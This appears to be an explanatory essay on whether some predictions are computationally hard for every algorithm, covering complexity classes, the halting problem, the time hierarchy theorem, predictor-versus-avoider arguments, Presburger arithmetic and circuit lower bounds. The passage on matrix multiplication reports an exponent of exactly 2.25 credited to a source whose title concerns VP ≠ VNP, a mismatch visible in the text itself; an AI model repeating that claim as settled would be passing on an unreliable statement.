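# Whether some prediction tasks are computationally hard for any algorithm, and what this implies for intelligence

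## What does it mean for a prediction to be hard for every algorithm?

Some events can be predicted without working through every step that leads to them. If today is a Monday, the day a billion days from now will be a Sunday, because dividing a billion by 7 leaves a remainder of 6. Some computer programs have a similar shortcut for predicting what their memory will hold after a billion steps, but for others the only known way to get the answer is to run all billion steps. Researchers in computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem takes, try to establish whether a faster method is impossible or has not yet been found.

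In a prediction task, a solver must answer a question about the outcome of a process before seeing that outcome. The process may be a running program, a chain of deductions from a set of rules, a board game under perfect play, a simulation, a physical system such as the atmosphere, or a sequence whose next symbol a learner has to guess. Complexity theory bears on intelligence because it classifies tasks regardless of who solves them. The investment firm Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* argues that nobody can derive a bound from the word "intelligence", whereas a bound on a problem holds for any solver, however clever. That is true of proved bounds, but the essay's own examples, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities, are subject to two qualifications that matter a great deal for prediction. They are hard only if a famous unproved assumption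 holds, and even then only on the worst inputs.

### Missing information, missing algorithms and cost

A prediction can fail for lack of information. Nobody can work out the top card of a well-shuffled deck by thinking harder, and in a chaotic system such as the weather, small gaps in what forecasters know about today's conditions grow until the forecast is useless. A prediction can also fail because no algorithm for the task exists. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop. Finally, a prediction can fail because of running time alone, when the predictor has all the information and a correct method, but the method takes longer than anyone can wait.

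A prediction is computationally hard when finding the answer would take too much computation, as in factoring large numbers. A 400-digit number completely determines its prime factors, so no further measurement is needed, and trying every smaller number in turn would eventually find them. Yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, there are numbers of about that length whose factors nobody knows and nobody could expect to find with existing computers and algorithms.

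### Counting steps

An algorithm is a precise list of instructions that a person or machine can follow without judgement. Mole (2025) explains in *Computational Complexity* that computer scientists measure a task by how many simple operations it requires. They express that number as a function of n, the length of the input. For a task about numbers, n is the count of digits, not the number itself. Euclid's method for deciding whether two numbers share a factor needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit, or about 2,000 for a pair of 400-digit numbers. Trial division on one 400-digit number can take 10^200 divisions, even if it stops at the square root.

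The important distinction is between polynomial growth, where the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, and exponential growth, where each extra unit of input multiplies the number of steps. The difference is small when n is small. The times below assume a billion steps per second.

| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
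| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.1 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware helps an exponential-time algorithm much less than a polynomial-time one. On a machine a thousand times faster, the n² algorithm could handle inputs about 32 times as long in the same time, while the 2ⁿ algorithm could handle inputs only about 10 units longer.

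Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds proposed in the mid-1960s that "solvable in polynomial time" should stand for "solvable in practice", and most of the field adopted the convention. It doesn't always match what is practical. An algorithm that takes n^1000 steps counts as feasible, even though it is useless. The convention also classes an algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps as infeasible, though it would finish in two steps at n = 1,000,000.

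### Upper and lower bounds

Any correct algorithm for a task gives an upper bound on the time, memory or circuitry the task needs. Proving a lower bound means showing that every algorithm for the task needs at least a stated amount. Lower bounds are much harder to prove, because the proof must rule out methods that nobody has thought of. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Fortnow, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example for the task of deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. The proposed algorithm computes the network's eigenvalues (a list of numbers derived from its table of links) and answers yes whenever two of them, at prime-numbered places in the list, differ by more than 1/k. This algorithm fails, but a proof that the task has no fast algorithm must rule out this one and infinitely many others, including those that do nothing resembling a search.

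Sometimes the two bounds meet. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and how far anyone could lower the exponent had been an open question since 1969. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI proved the answer is exactly 2.25, meaning that some method achieves this exponent and no method in the same arithmetic model has a lower one. The model matters because a lower bound always concerns an exact description of what a machine may do in one step.

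### Worst case and average case

By default, an algorithm's running time on inputs of length n means its running time on the slowest input of that length. A worst-case lower bound therefore does not rule out a predictor that is fast and correct nearly all the time. For example, the best known algorithms for satisfiability, the standard hard problem of logic, take exponential time in the worst case, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it as a problem that can often be solved in polynomial time on average or on large families of practical inputs.

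Average-case hardness is a stronger claim than worst-case hardness, and it is only meaningful for a specified distribution of inputs. Cryptographers need it because a code that is hard to break for only a few keys is not secure. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how often hard problems are hard, if truly hard problems exist, as one of the questions tied to the difficulty of proving hardness at all.

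Such bounds describe growth as n increases without limit, so they also don't directly show how hard any particular prediction is. For example, a theorem about chess on an n-by-n board has no direct consequence for the 8-by-8 board, because its size is fixed.

### The classes

Complexity theorists sort problems into classes by the resources they need. Five of these classes are enough for most questions about prediction.

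P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Deciding by Euclid's method whether two numbers share a factor is an example.

NP contains the yes-or-no problems where every "yes" has a short certificate that can be checked in polynomial time. The usual example is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any choice of values for n true-or-false variables makes a given logical formula true. Checking one choice is quick, but there are 2ⁿ choices. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, though most researchers expect that it does not.

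PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. One example is deciding whether the first player can force a win from a given position in Go on an n-by-n board, if play stops after n² rounds and the player with more stones wins. A program can work through the lines of play one at a time and reuse the same memory for each, so it needs little more memory than a single game takes up, even though the number of possible games is enormous.

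EXPTIME contains the problems solvable in exponential time, such as chess on an n-by-n board with no cap on the length of play. A single game may pass through exponentially many positions before it ends, so the memory-saving method that works for the shortened Go does not apply.

NC is the class of problems within P that a polynomial number of processors, all working at once, can solve in a number of successive steps that grows only as a power of log n. For example, processors can add a million numbers in 20 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. NC matters for prediction because how early a prediction arrives depends partly on the number of successive steps. A predictor with enough processors could reach the outcome before the process does, even if it did no less total work.

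NC is contained in P, P in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXPTIME. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that machines with sufficiently more time can solve strictly more problems, which implies that P and EXPTIME differ. At least one of NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME must therefore be strictly larger than the class before it, but their theorem does not determine which.

### Translation and completeness

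Most of what researchers know about the difficulty of individual problems comes from translating one problem into another. Here is a standard translation. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as

(p₁ or p₂ or p₃) and (not-p₁ or p₂ or not-p₃) and (p₁ or not-p₂ or not-p₃).

The task is to choose truth values so that every clause has at least one true alternative. We can turn this into a problem about a drawing. Each clause becomes a triangle with its three alternatives as corners, and a line joins any two corners that contradict each other, such as p₁ in one triangle and not-p₁ in another. The new problem is whether we can pick three corners with no line between any two of them. Corners of the same triangle are joined, so we must take one from each triangle, and we can never take two that contradict each other. Picking p₂, p₂ and p₁ works, and it corresponds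 to making p₁ and p₂ true, which satisfies the formula. In general, a formula with m clauses has a solution exactly when its drawing has m corners with no line between any two of them.

The drawing takes only polynomial time to produce, so a fast algorithm for picking unjoined corners (the problem called Independent Set) would give a fast algorithm for 3-SAT. Therefore, if 3-SAT is hard, Independent Set is hard too.

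A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed independently in the early 1970s that SAT is NP-complete. They did this by writing the conditions for a certificate-checking machine to accept its input within the allowed time as one long formula, which has a solution exactly when the machine accepts some certificate. In 1972 Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems, including SAT. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of them would yield one for every problem in NP.

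Other classes also have complete problems. The shortened Go is PSPACE-complete and the uncapped chess is EXPTIME-complete. For P, where the translations themselves must be easy to run in parallel, one complete problem is to find the output of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with given inputs. This takes little computation, since one can evaluate the gates in order. But this method can evaluate a gate only after the gates that feed it, and if some parallel method could avoid that delay in general, every problem in P could be sped up in the same way.

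Completeness also shows what a hardness claim depends on. Uncapped chess is unconditionally hard. P and EXPTIME are known to differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm decides every position on every size of board. Other claims depend on unproven assumptions. SAT is hard if P and NP differ, and circuit evaluation resists parallel speed-up if NC is smaller than P.

### Why "every algorithm" should include brains and neural networks

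Theorists usually prove these results for the Turing machine, an imaginary device with a finite set of internal states that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. Applying the results to anything else requires a further claim, usually the Church-Turing thesis. In its original 1936 form, the thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever a person can compute by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. This links an informal idea to an exact one, and Alan Turing thought it could not be proved mathematically, but the evidence for it is good. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) point to four very different definitions of computability from 1936 that cover exactly the same functions, and to the failure of every attempt since then to find a counterexample.

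A Turing machine can reproduce any artificial neural network that runs on an ordinary computer, because the network consists of arithmetic. The 1936 thesis does not establish that a Turing machine can also simulate a brain, because Church and Turing made a claim about rule-following on paper. That a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any desired accuracy is a separate claim, which depends on the laws of physics and remains open. Philosophers have sometimes written as if the thesis settled the question. John Searle held in 1992 that it follows "trivially" from the thesis that a computer can simulate the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) rejects this inference. The proposed examples of physical systems that a Turing machine could not simulate are exotic, such as machines that double their speed at every step, or waves with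 starting conditions that may be physically impossible. None of them gives any particular reason to think that brains cannot be simulated.

A lower bound on running time would mean little if some other device could do the same work exponentially faster. The stronger, extended Church-Turing thesis is that if any physical device solves a problem in T steps, a Turing machine can solve it in at most some fixed power of T steps. This holds for familiar hardware. A conventional computer can jump straight to any memory location, and a Turing machine can imitate it by taking roughly the cube of the number of steps. The cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so the distinction between polynomial and exponential time is the same on both machines, though a more precise result, such as an exponent of 2.25, may differ.

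Many statements of the efficient thesis allow the Turing machine to toss coins. Most theorists expect coins to help little, but the proof that P and EXPTIME differ covers only machines without them. In June 2026, Fortnow still listed it as an open problem whether algorithms without coins can match every polynomial-time coin-tossing algorithm in less than exponential time.

Quantum computers are the serious challenge to the efficient thesis. Peter Shor's quantum algorithm factors numbers in polynomial time, which no known algorithm for ordinary computers does. If factoring is hard for ordinary machines, and someone builds a quantum computer large and reliable enough to run Shor's algorithm at any scale, the thesis is false. Experimenters have also tried to show a quantum advantage on tasks designed for that purpose. IBM and the University of Chicago reported one such demonstration, in which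 a quantum computer generates patterns that are supposed to be infeasible for ordinary machines to reproduce, with a built-in structure for detecting errors. Checking the output is the weak point of such experiments, according to UChicago News' *IBM, UChicago demonstrate 'quantum advantage,' outperforming traditional computers with a quantum computer*. More than five years after the first such claim, Hangleiter was still opening talks by polling physicists on whether anyone had achieved quantum advantage (*Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, 2026).

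Most of the hard problems in these classes would still appear hard even for a perfect quantum computer. An ordinary machine with polynomial memory can reproduce anything a quantum computer does in polynomial time, though it may take far longer, and nobody has found a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for an NP-complete problem. For plain search, the best quantum method, Lov Grover's algorithm, reduces the number of steps to about its square root. If quantum steps were as fast as ordinary ones, the 2^100-step search in the table would take 2^50 steps, or 13 days instead of 40 trillion years, but at n = 200 the quantum search would itself take 40 trillion years.

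## Must predicting a program sometimes take as long as running it?

A program's text and input determine everything it will do, so its behaviour can't be hard to predict for lack of information. This makes programs a good place to look for predictions that are hard for every algorithm. Some questions about programs have no algorithm that always answers them, and others have one that can't be made much faster.

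### The halting problem

Running a program doesn't solve the halting problem. If the program stops, we find out, but if it is still running after a year, it may stop later or run forever.

The proof that no algorithm solves the problem goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. Suppose that someone has written a program H that does solve it. Given the text of any program p and any input, H always finishes, and it correctly outputs either "stops" or "runs forever". A programmer could then use H to write another program, D, which takes a program text p as its input and works like this:

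1. Run H to find out whether p stops when its input is p's own text.
2. If H outputs "stops", go into an endless loop.
3. If H outputs "runs forever", stop.

D can take its own text as input, just as a compiler can compile its own source code. If H outputs "stops" for D on this input, D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Proofs of this form are called diagonal arguments. They construct a case that runs a supposedly perfect predictor on itself and then does the opposite of what was predicted.

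### Adding a time limit

The question of whether a program stops becomes solvable once we add a time limit. We can find out whether it stops within a trillion steps by running it for that many steps. The remaining question is whether some cleverer method always gets the answer sooner.

Suppose that a predictor B is always right about the trillion-step question and never takes more than a billion steps. We construct D as before, with B in place of H, and run it on its own text. B produces its output within about a billion steps. If the output is "stops in time", D loops forever. If it is "does not stop in time", D stops at once, well within the trillion steps. Either way, B is wrong. This proof requires B to finish early enough that D still has time to do the opposite, while the original required only that H finish eventually.

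For a fixed limit, a predictor can answer correctly for every program up to some length by storing the answers in a huge table. But D contains the predictor, including its table, so D is longer than any program in the table. Therefore, every fast predictor fails on some program slightly longer than itself.

In the general version of the task, the limit T is part of the question. A trillion takes 13 digits to write, and each further digit multiplies the number of steps by ten, so the time needed to run the program for T steps grows exponentially with the length of the question. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, so it is unconditionally hard, like uncapped chess.

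### The time hierarchy theorem

Hartmanis and Stearns's 1965 theorem, which separates P from EXPTIME, extends this kind of argument to every level of difficulty. The proof starts with a time limit f(n), such as n² steps for inputs of length n, and an infinite table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text. Each entry is the row program's yes-or-no output on the column's text, or "no" if the program has not finished within f(n) steps.

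| | Text of P₁ | Text of P₂ | Text of P₃ | Text of P₄ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P₁ | **yes** | no | no | yes |
| P₂ | yes | **no** | yes | yes |
| P₃ | no | no | **yes** | no |
| P₄ | yes | yes | no | **no** |
| Diagonal reversed | no | yes | no | yes |

The bottom row differs from every other row in at least one place, so no program produces it within the limit. A program that exceeds the limit only on short inputs can't produce it either, because adding comments to the program's text yields longer versions of the same program.

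With more time, though, a program can produce the bottom row. It reads a text p, simulates p on that text for f(n) steps, and reverses the output. This takes more than f(n) steps, because the simulator must look up p's instructions, manage p's memory and count the steps. Hartmanis and Stearns's simulation took about f(n)² steps. In 1966 Fred Hennie and Stearns found one that takes only about f(n) log f(n).

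The sharpened theorem covers any time limit f(n) that a machine can count off in about f(n) steps. For each such limit, some yes-or-no problem can be solved in about f(n) log f(n) steps, but not by any algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than f(n). When f(n) is a trillion, the logarithm (to base 2) is about 40. On idealised computers that can jump to any memory location, the gap shrinks to a constant factor. The theorem also applies inside P, where some problems can be solved in n^5000 steps but not in n^4999.

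So the answer is yes, up to a modest factor, but only for some programs. The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that every fast predictor gets some programs wrong, but those programs may be rare or contrived. Many programs have shortcuts. If a program counts down from a trillion and then stops, anyone who reads it can tell what will happen without running it.

The theorem also doesn't rule out speedups by a constant factor. A Turing machine can pack several symbols into one cell and do the work of several steps in one, so any program can run faster by any constant factor, though this requires a larger table of instructions. Because the theorem limits steps rather than seconds, a computer a thousand times faster than the one running the program can predict the result early by simulating the program.

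The proof fails for predictors that toss coins because the contrary program would then toss coins too, and the predictor only has to be right about programs that don't. The same construction is widely used elsewhere, for example to show that no learner can master every pattern, and some researchers have applied the theorem to language models.

### A bound for a question programmers ask

The problem in the bottom row was constructed only for the proof. According to *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025), few natural problems have unconditional lower bounds on time, and those that do tend to be at least as hard as simulating a time-limited Turing machine.

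Majumdar (2026), in *Pushdown Reachability Requires N² Time on Multitape Turing Machines*, added a lower bound for a problem that is itself a prediction task. A pushdown system is a simplified model of a program whose functions call one another. It has a finite set of control points and a stack that records where to return after each call. The task is to decide whether some run that starts at one given control point with an empty stack reaches a second given point. Tools that check software for errors routinely solve this problem, and the standard methods take time roughly proportional to the cube of the number of control points.

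Majumdar proved that no algorithm on a multitape Turing machine (one with several tapes) can analyse a pushdown system of size N in substantially fewer than N² steps. The proof encodes a computation of T steps in a pushdown system of size about √T. If an algorithm could analyse such systems in, say, N^1.9 steps, it would predict T-step computations in about T^0.95 steps, which would contradict the time hierarchy theorem. That still leaves a gap between N² and N³.

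### Tasks with no best algorithm

Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some tasks have no fastest program. For any program that performs such a task in t(n) steps, there is another that takes only about log t(n) steps on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be improved on in the same way, and so on without end.

Blum's tasks are artificial, and the proof is another diagonal argument. He defined each one so that its answers disagree with every program that works too quickly, so a solver must keep checking a growing list of programs. A solver can run faster by storing the relevant facts about the first hundred programs in advance, and faster still by storing them for the first thousand. No procedure can find these facts in general, so there is no systematic way to keep making the solver faster.

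No algorithm can solve the time-limited halting problem much faster than running the program in the worst case. Running the program gives an upper bound on the time needed, and the diagonal argument gives a lower bound that is nearly as large.

### Saving memory instead of time

A program that runs for t steps can use up to t cells of memory. For 50 years, the best general method for computing its result in less memory still needed about t/log t cells. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) reduced this to about √(t log t) for multitape Turing machines. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, that is about 6 million cells instead of 25 billion.

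The method divides a run of t steps into stretches of b steps, and the tapes into blocks of b cells. The contents of a block at the end of one stretch depend on a few blocks from earlier stretches, which depend on still earlier ones, forming a tree up to t/b levels high. The obvious way to evaluate this tree stores b cells at each level, or t in total, which saves no memory. But James Cook and Ian Mertz published a method in 2024 that reuses the same working memory at every level. It needs about b cells plus a small amount of bookkeeping per level, or roughly b + (t/b) log b in total. Setting b = √(t log t) balances the two terms.

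A predictor that uses this simulation can get the right answer with very little memory, but only long after the program itself would have finished. The simulation repeatedly recomputes values instead of storing them, and a single operation on one block can take time exponential in b. For a trillion-step program, that is roughly 2 to the power of 6 million steps.

The result does yield a new lower bound on time. Williams showed that deciding whether a program will stop without using more than k cells of memory takes nearly n² steps on a multitape machine, where k is written as a row of k marks and n is the length of the question. If n^1.9 steps were enough, his simulation could solve every problem solvable in n cells in about n^0.95 cells, and a hierarchy theorem for memory rules that out.

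Nobody has extended the square-root saving to computers that can jump to any memory location. For coin-tossing and quantum machines that run for t steps, *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) reduces the memory only to about t/√(log t), which is about a sixth of t when t is a trillion.

A recent result saves time on a different task, which is deciding whether a nondeterministic program accepts. Such a program makes guesses as it runs, and it accepts if any sequence of guesses leads it to accept. With t guesses, there are up to 2^t possible runs. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) showed in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* that an ordinary program can decide this in about 2^(t/√(log t)) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. This is faster than trying every run, but it doesn't provide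 a faster way to follow a single run.

### Predicting oneself

The predictor fails on program D because D can access the prediction and base its behavior on it. People can also change their behavior in response to a prediction, and several philosophers and physicists have tried to draw conclusions about human choice from this.

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) treats decision makers as programs that output yes or no, with silence at the deadline counting as no. The diagonal argument then implies that any general method for predicting their decisions "must sometimes take longer" than the decisions themselves. Lloyd concludes that people feel free, even if physics determines their choices, because they can't know what they will decide until they have thought it through.

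The theorem supports only part of Lloyd's claim. He also wrote that anyone who wants to predict a decision must put in at least as much effort, on average, as the person making it, but the theorem shows only that this much effort is sometimes needed. A man who agonises for an hour over a menu and then orders what he always orders is easy to predict, and he could have predicted his own order without the hour of thought.

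Scott Aaronson pointed out in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that such arguments also can't rule out one agent, Alice, predicting a different agent, Bob. The time hierarchy theorem is nearly tight, so a program that takes n^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes n² steps. If Alice has slightly more computing power than Bob uses, and knows his program and his inputs, she can predict what he will do by running his program.

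### Rivals who react to the forecast

Bob may try to avoid being predicted. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described an agent who wants above all to prove the predictor wrong. The agent has at least two options, and gains more by surprising the predictor than it could lose by choosing a worse option. The agent also has all the information the predictor uses, and can work out everything that follows from it before the deadline.

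Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help, because the agent can reconstruct it. If the predictor's information implied that the agent would take option A, the agent would work this out and choose something else. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven concluded that some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, whatever the predictor's knowledge and computing power.

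Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the argument has a hidden premise that the predictor and the avoider can both have enough time to finish. The predictor has to work out what the avoider will do, and the avoider has to reproduce the predictor's calculation, so the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. If each must do more than the other, they can't both have enough time. The prediction is correct if only the predictor finishes, but if only the avoider finishes, the predictor can only guess.

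I think this reply succeeds against Scriven's strong conclusion.

The time hierarchy theorem supports the same conclusion, since in general neither side can reproduce the other's reasoning in much less time than the reasoning took. The weaker claims that remain are that for every avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power to succeed, and for every predictor there could be an avoider with enough to escape. Scriven needed a single avoider who escapes every possible predictor. An avoider who could put off the choice until the calculation was done would do this, but Lewis and Richardson answered that the predictor could then be equally patient, and neither would ever stop.

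No amount of computing power guarantees a correct forecast if the predictor must first announce it to the system being predicted. A lamp wired to switch on when it receives the forecast "off", and off when it receives "on", makes every such forecast wrong. An onlooker who keeps their own forecast from the lamp can still predict it perfectly. Scriven argued that agents can also defeat announced percentages. If told that they will pick from the first half of the options r% of the time, they do so (100 − r)% of the time. This rule fails at r = 50, where the forecast comes true, so an agent trying to defeat every forecast would need a different response to that number.

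Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved limits on inference that hold however much computing time is available. He defines an "inference device" as anything in the universe that someone can set up in various ways and that reaches a yes-or-no conclusion. A device infers a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about the quantity's value, some setup guarantees a correct conclusion. For every device, there is at least one yes-or-no question whose answer it cannot infer, such as whether its own conclusion will be "no".

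His theorem about pairs of devices has a short proof. Suppose that two devices can each infer the other's conclusion, and that any setup of one is compatible with any setup of the other. Then we can set up the first to answer "Will the second conclude yes?" and the second to answer "Will the first conclude no?" If the first concludes yes, the second must conclude yes, which means the first concludes no. If the first concludes no, the second must conclude no, which means the first concludes yes. Both cases are contradictory, so at least one of the devices cannot infer the other's conclusion.

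This shows only that two devices cannot both be guaranteed to predict each other correctly on every question. One device may still infer the other perfectly, and both may be right nearly all the time.

### Two equally powerful minds

Suppose Alice and Bob can each carry out a trillion steps before a deadline, each knows the other's program and inputs, and simulating one step of the other's thinking takes five steps. If Bob uses 10 billion steps to make his decision and ignores Alice, she can simulate him in 50 billion and have most of her time left. If he uses his whole trillion, simulating him would take her 5 trillion, so she will miss the deadline unless his decision can be predicted without simulating every step.

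Suppose they now play a game in which each picks heads or tails, Alice wins if the picks match, and Bob wins if they differ. Each would like to simulate the other, but the other's reasoning includes a simulation of them, so they can't both finish with the same number of steps. Bob can also defend himself with less computation by letting a random device choose, as Scriven mentioned. With two options, this holds Alice to a success rate of one half, even if she has far more computing power. Without such a device, a modest advantage in computing power could be enough to win. If Alice could carry out 10 trillion steps, she could simulate all of Bob's trillion steps and still have half her time left.

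In most dealings between equals, unlike in this game, neither side gains by being unpredictable. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road each correctly predict that the other will keep to the usual side, and neither has to simulate the other's brain to do so.

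## How much work does it take to find out what follows from a set of rules?

The rules of chess determine who wins from any position under perfect play, and the axioms of a mathematical theory determine which statements follow from them. As with programs, the only obstacle to finding the answer is the amount of computation required. Some of the largest unconditional lower bounds in complexity theory apply to questions of this kind that people were already asking for other reasons.

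### Addition without multiplication

Presburger arithmetic is a language for statements about the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It has addition, equality, "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number", but no multiplication of one variable by another. Here is a sample sentence:

For every y greater than 7, there are numbers a and b such that y = a + a + a + b + b + b + b + b.

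3s and 5s can add up to any whole number above 7, because 8 = 3 + 5, 9 = 3 + 3 + 3 and 10 = 5 + 5, and adding more 3s gives all the rest. Haase's *A Survival Guide to Presburger Arithmetic* uses the general version of this puzzle to show what the language can express.

In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger, a student in Warsaw, published a method for finding out whether any such sentence is true. It removes the variables one at a time. For example, "there is an x such that x + x = y" becomes "y is even". But each removal can make the rest of the sentence much longer, and even an improved version from the 1970s takes triply exponential time in the worst case.

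In *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, Fischer and Rabin (1974) proved that for some constant c above zero, and for every sufficiently large n, any algorithm that decides whether sentences of Presburger arithmetic are true takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n. If c were 1/10, for example, the bound for 100 symbols would be 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308, and every ten additional symbols would square it.

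The bound also covers procedures that may guess. If every true sentence had a fairly short proof, such a procedure could guess the proof and check it faster than the bound allows. So for any complete set of axioms that is easy to recognise, some true sentences have no proof much shorter than 2^(2^(cn)) symbols. Even someone who somehow knew that such a sentence was true couldn't write down a proof of it.

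Short sentences can be this hard because they can describe enormous numbers. *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* (Pakhomov and Daoud, 2026) shows how to define multiplication by large numbers using addition alone. The construction starts with a formula for multiplying by 0, 1 or 2. Each round turns a formula for multiplying by numbers up to N into one for numbers up to N², since every y up to N² equals y₁ × y₂ + y₃ for some y₁, y₂ and y₃ no larger than N. After n rounds, the formula covers multiplication by numbers up to 2^(2^n). Each round uses the previous formula four times, which would make the length grow exponentially, but a standard trick replaces the four copies with one copy that applies to each item on a list of four.

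Fischer and Rabin extended a similar construction to numbers with enough digits to record every step of a doubly exponential computation. A short sentence can then state that a correct record ending in "yes" exists. Deciding whether the sentence is true amounts to predicting the computation's answer, and by the time hierarchy theorem, no algorithm can predict every such computation much faster than by running it.

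Engineers who check software routinely use Presburger arithmetic. The hardest sentences to decide switch many times between "for every" and "there is", but Haase points out that practical problems rarely need this. Sentences with only a few switches take much less computation to decide.

### A circuit larger than the universe

Fischer and Rabin's theorem doesn't establish how long a sentence must be before it becomes hard to decide. If c were tiny, all sentences of practical length might be easy. Stockmeyer and Meyer, in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, calculated a specific figure for a different logic. The result first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis but wasn't published in a journal until 2002.

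Stockmeyer and Meyer used a logic called WS1S (short for "weak monadic second-order theory of one successor"), which is about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and finite sets of them. Its sentences can express that one number comes right after another, that a number belongs to a set, or that something holds for every number or for some finite set. For example, ∀A∃a a∉A means that for every finite set A there is a number a outside it, which is true. They added some common abbreviations, such as decimal numerals and the sign <, which brought the alphabet to 63 symbols.

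"Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem in Logic" proves a limit for a formal language that describes whole numbers and finite sets of them. Any circuit that correctly decides whether each sentence of up to 610 symbols is true has more than 10^125 gates. The proof measures circuit size instead of running time because a machine with a big enough table of answers could look up any of these sentences almost at once. A circuit has to contain the table, so the table adds to the circuit's size.

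The proof begins by counting. There are 2^(2^430) yes-or-no functions of 430 bits, since each one assigns yes or no to each of 2^430 inputs. There are fewer circuits with 2^420 NAND gates (gates that output 0 only when both inputs are 1), so some of the functions have no circuit of that size. Let f be the first such function when all the functions are listed in dictionary order by their tables of answers.

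That description of f is one sentence long, even though any circuit that computes f must be gigantic. Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument to the Berry paradox, in which the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables" names that integer in eighteen syllables.

The remaining work is to write the description in WS1S. A finite set can stand for a long string of bits, with a 1 in position i if i belongs to the set. One set acts as a ruler, with blocks of 430 bits that count up from 0 in binary. A short formula enforces this by stating when a bit must change between one block and the next. Two more sets list the two inputs of every gate in a circuit, and another lists every gate's output during one run. The formula requires each output to be correct for that gate's inputs. It doesn't have to list the gates one by one, because "for every gate" takes the same few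 symbols for ten gates as for 2^420. The full formula for "some circuit with 2^420 gates computes this function" is 397 symbols long.

With this formula, Stockmeyer and Meyer could write, for each 430-bit input x, a 610-symbol sentence that is true exactly when f's answer on x is yes. Only 133 of the symbols, the digits of a number that encodes x, change from one input to the next.

Suppose a circuit decides all sentences of this length. We can attach a converter that uses at most about 2 × 10^11 gates to turn x into its sentence, and the combined circuit then computes f. Since f has no circuit with 2^420 NAND gates, and five NAND gates can replace any two-input gate, the combined circuit must have more than 2^420/5 gates. Almost all of them belong to the deciding circuit, which therefore has more than 2^417 gates, or about 3 × 10^125.

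For comparison, Stockmeyer and Meyer calculated that at most 10^125 protons would fit in the known universe if its radius is 20 billion light years. Astronomers now put the radius of the observable universe at about 46 billion light years, so about 12 times as many would fit. Two more symbols per sentence would raise the bound by more than that, because each one multiplies it by about ten.

Random numbers hardly help, since a coin-tossing circuit that is right with probability at least 2/3 on every sentence of up to 614 symbols also needs more than 10^125 gates. Stockmeyer and Meyer knew that the size of quantum circuits must grow exponentially too, but they had no specific number of gates. They guessed that a similar result for quantum circuits might need sentences of thousands of symbols.

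The theorem's main limitation is that it is only about circuits that never make a mistake. Stockmeyer and Meyer showed that a circuit with fewer than 10^124 gates gets more than 10^121 sentences wrong, but this is a negligible share of all the sentences of that length. They called the question of how common the hard sentences are "wide open". The theorem doesn't rule out a circuit of practical size that is right about nearly every sentence.

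### Chess and Go on large boards

A question about a board game can be written as a logical sentence. Fraenkel (1996) explains in *Combinatorial Games* that "White can win" means that there is a move for White such that for every reply by Black there is a move for White, and so on until White wins. Any two-player game has this switching between "there is" and "for every", which is also what makes Presburger sentences take so much work to decide.

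On an n-by-n chessboard, each square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in one of two colours, so there are at most 13^(n²) arrangements. A program can list them all, mark the checkmates as lost for the player to move, and work backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. When the program can mark no more positions, the rest are draws. This takes exponential time, so generalised chess is in EXPTIME.

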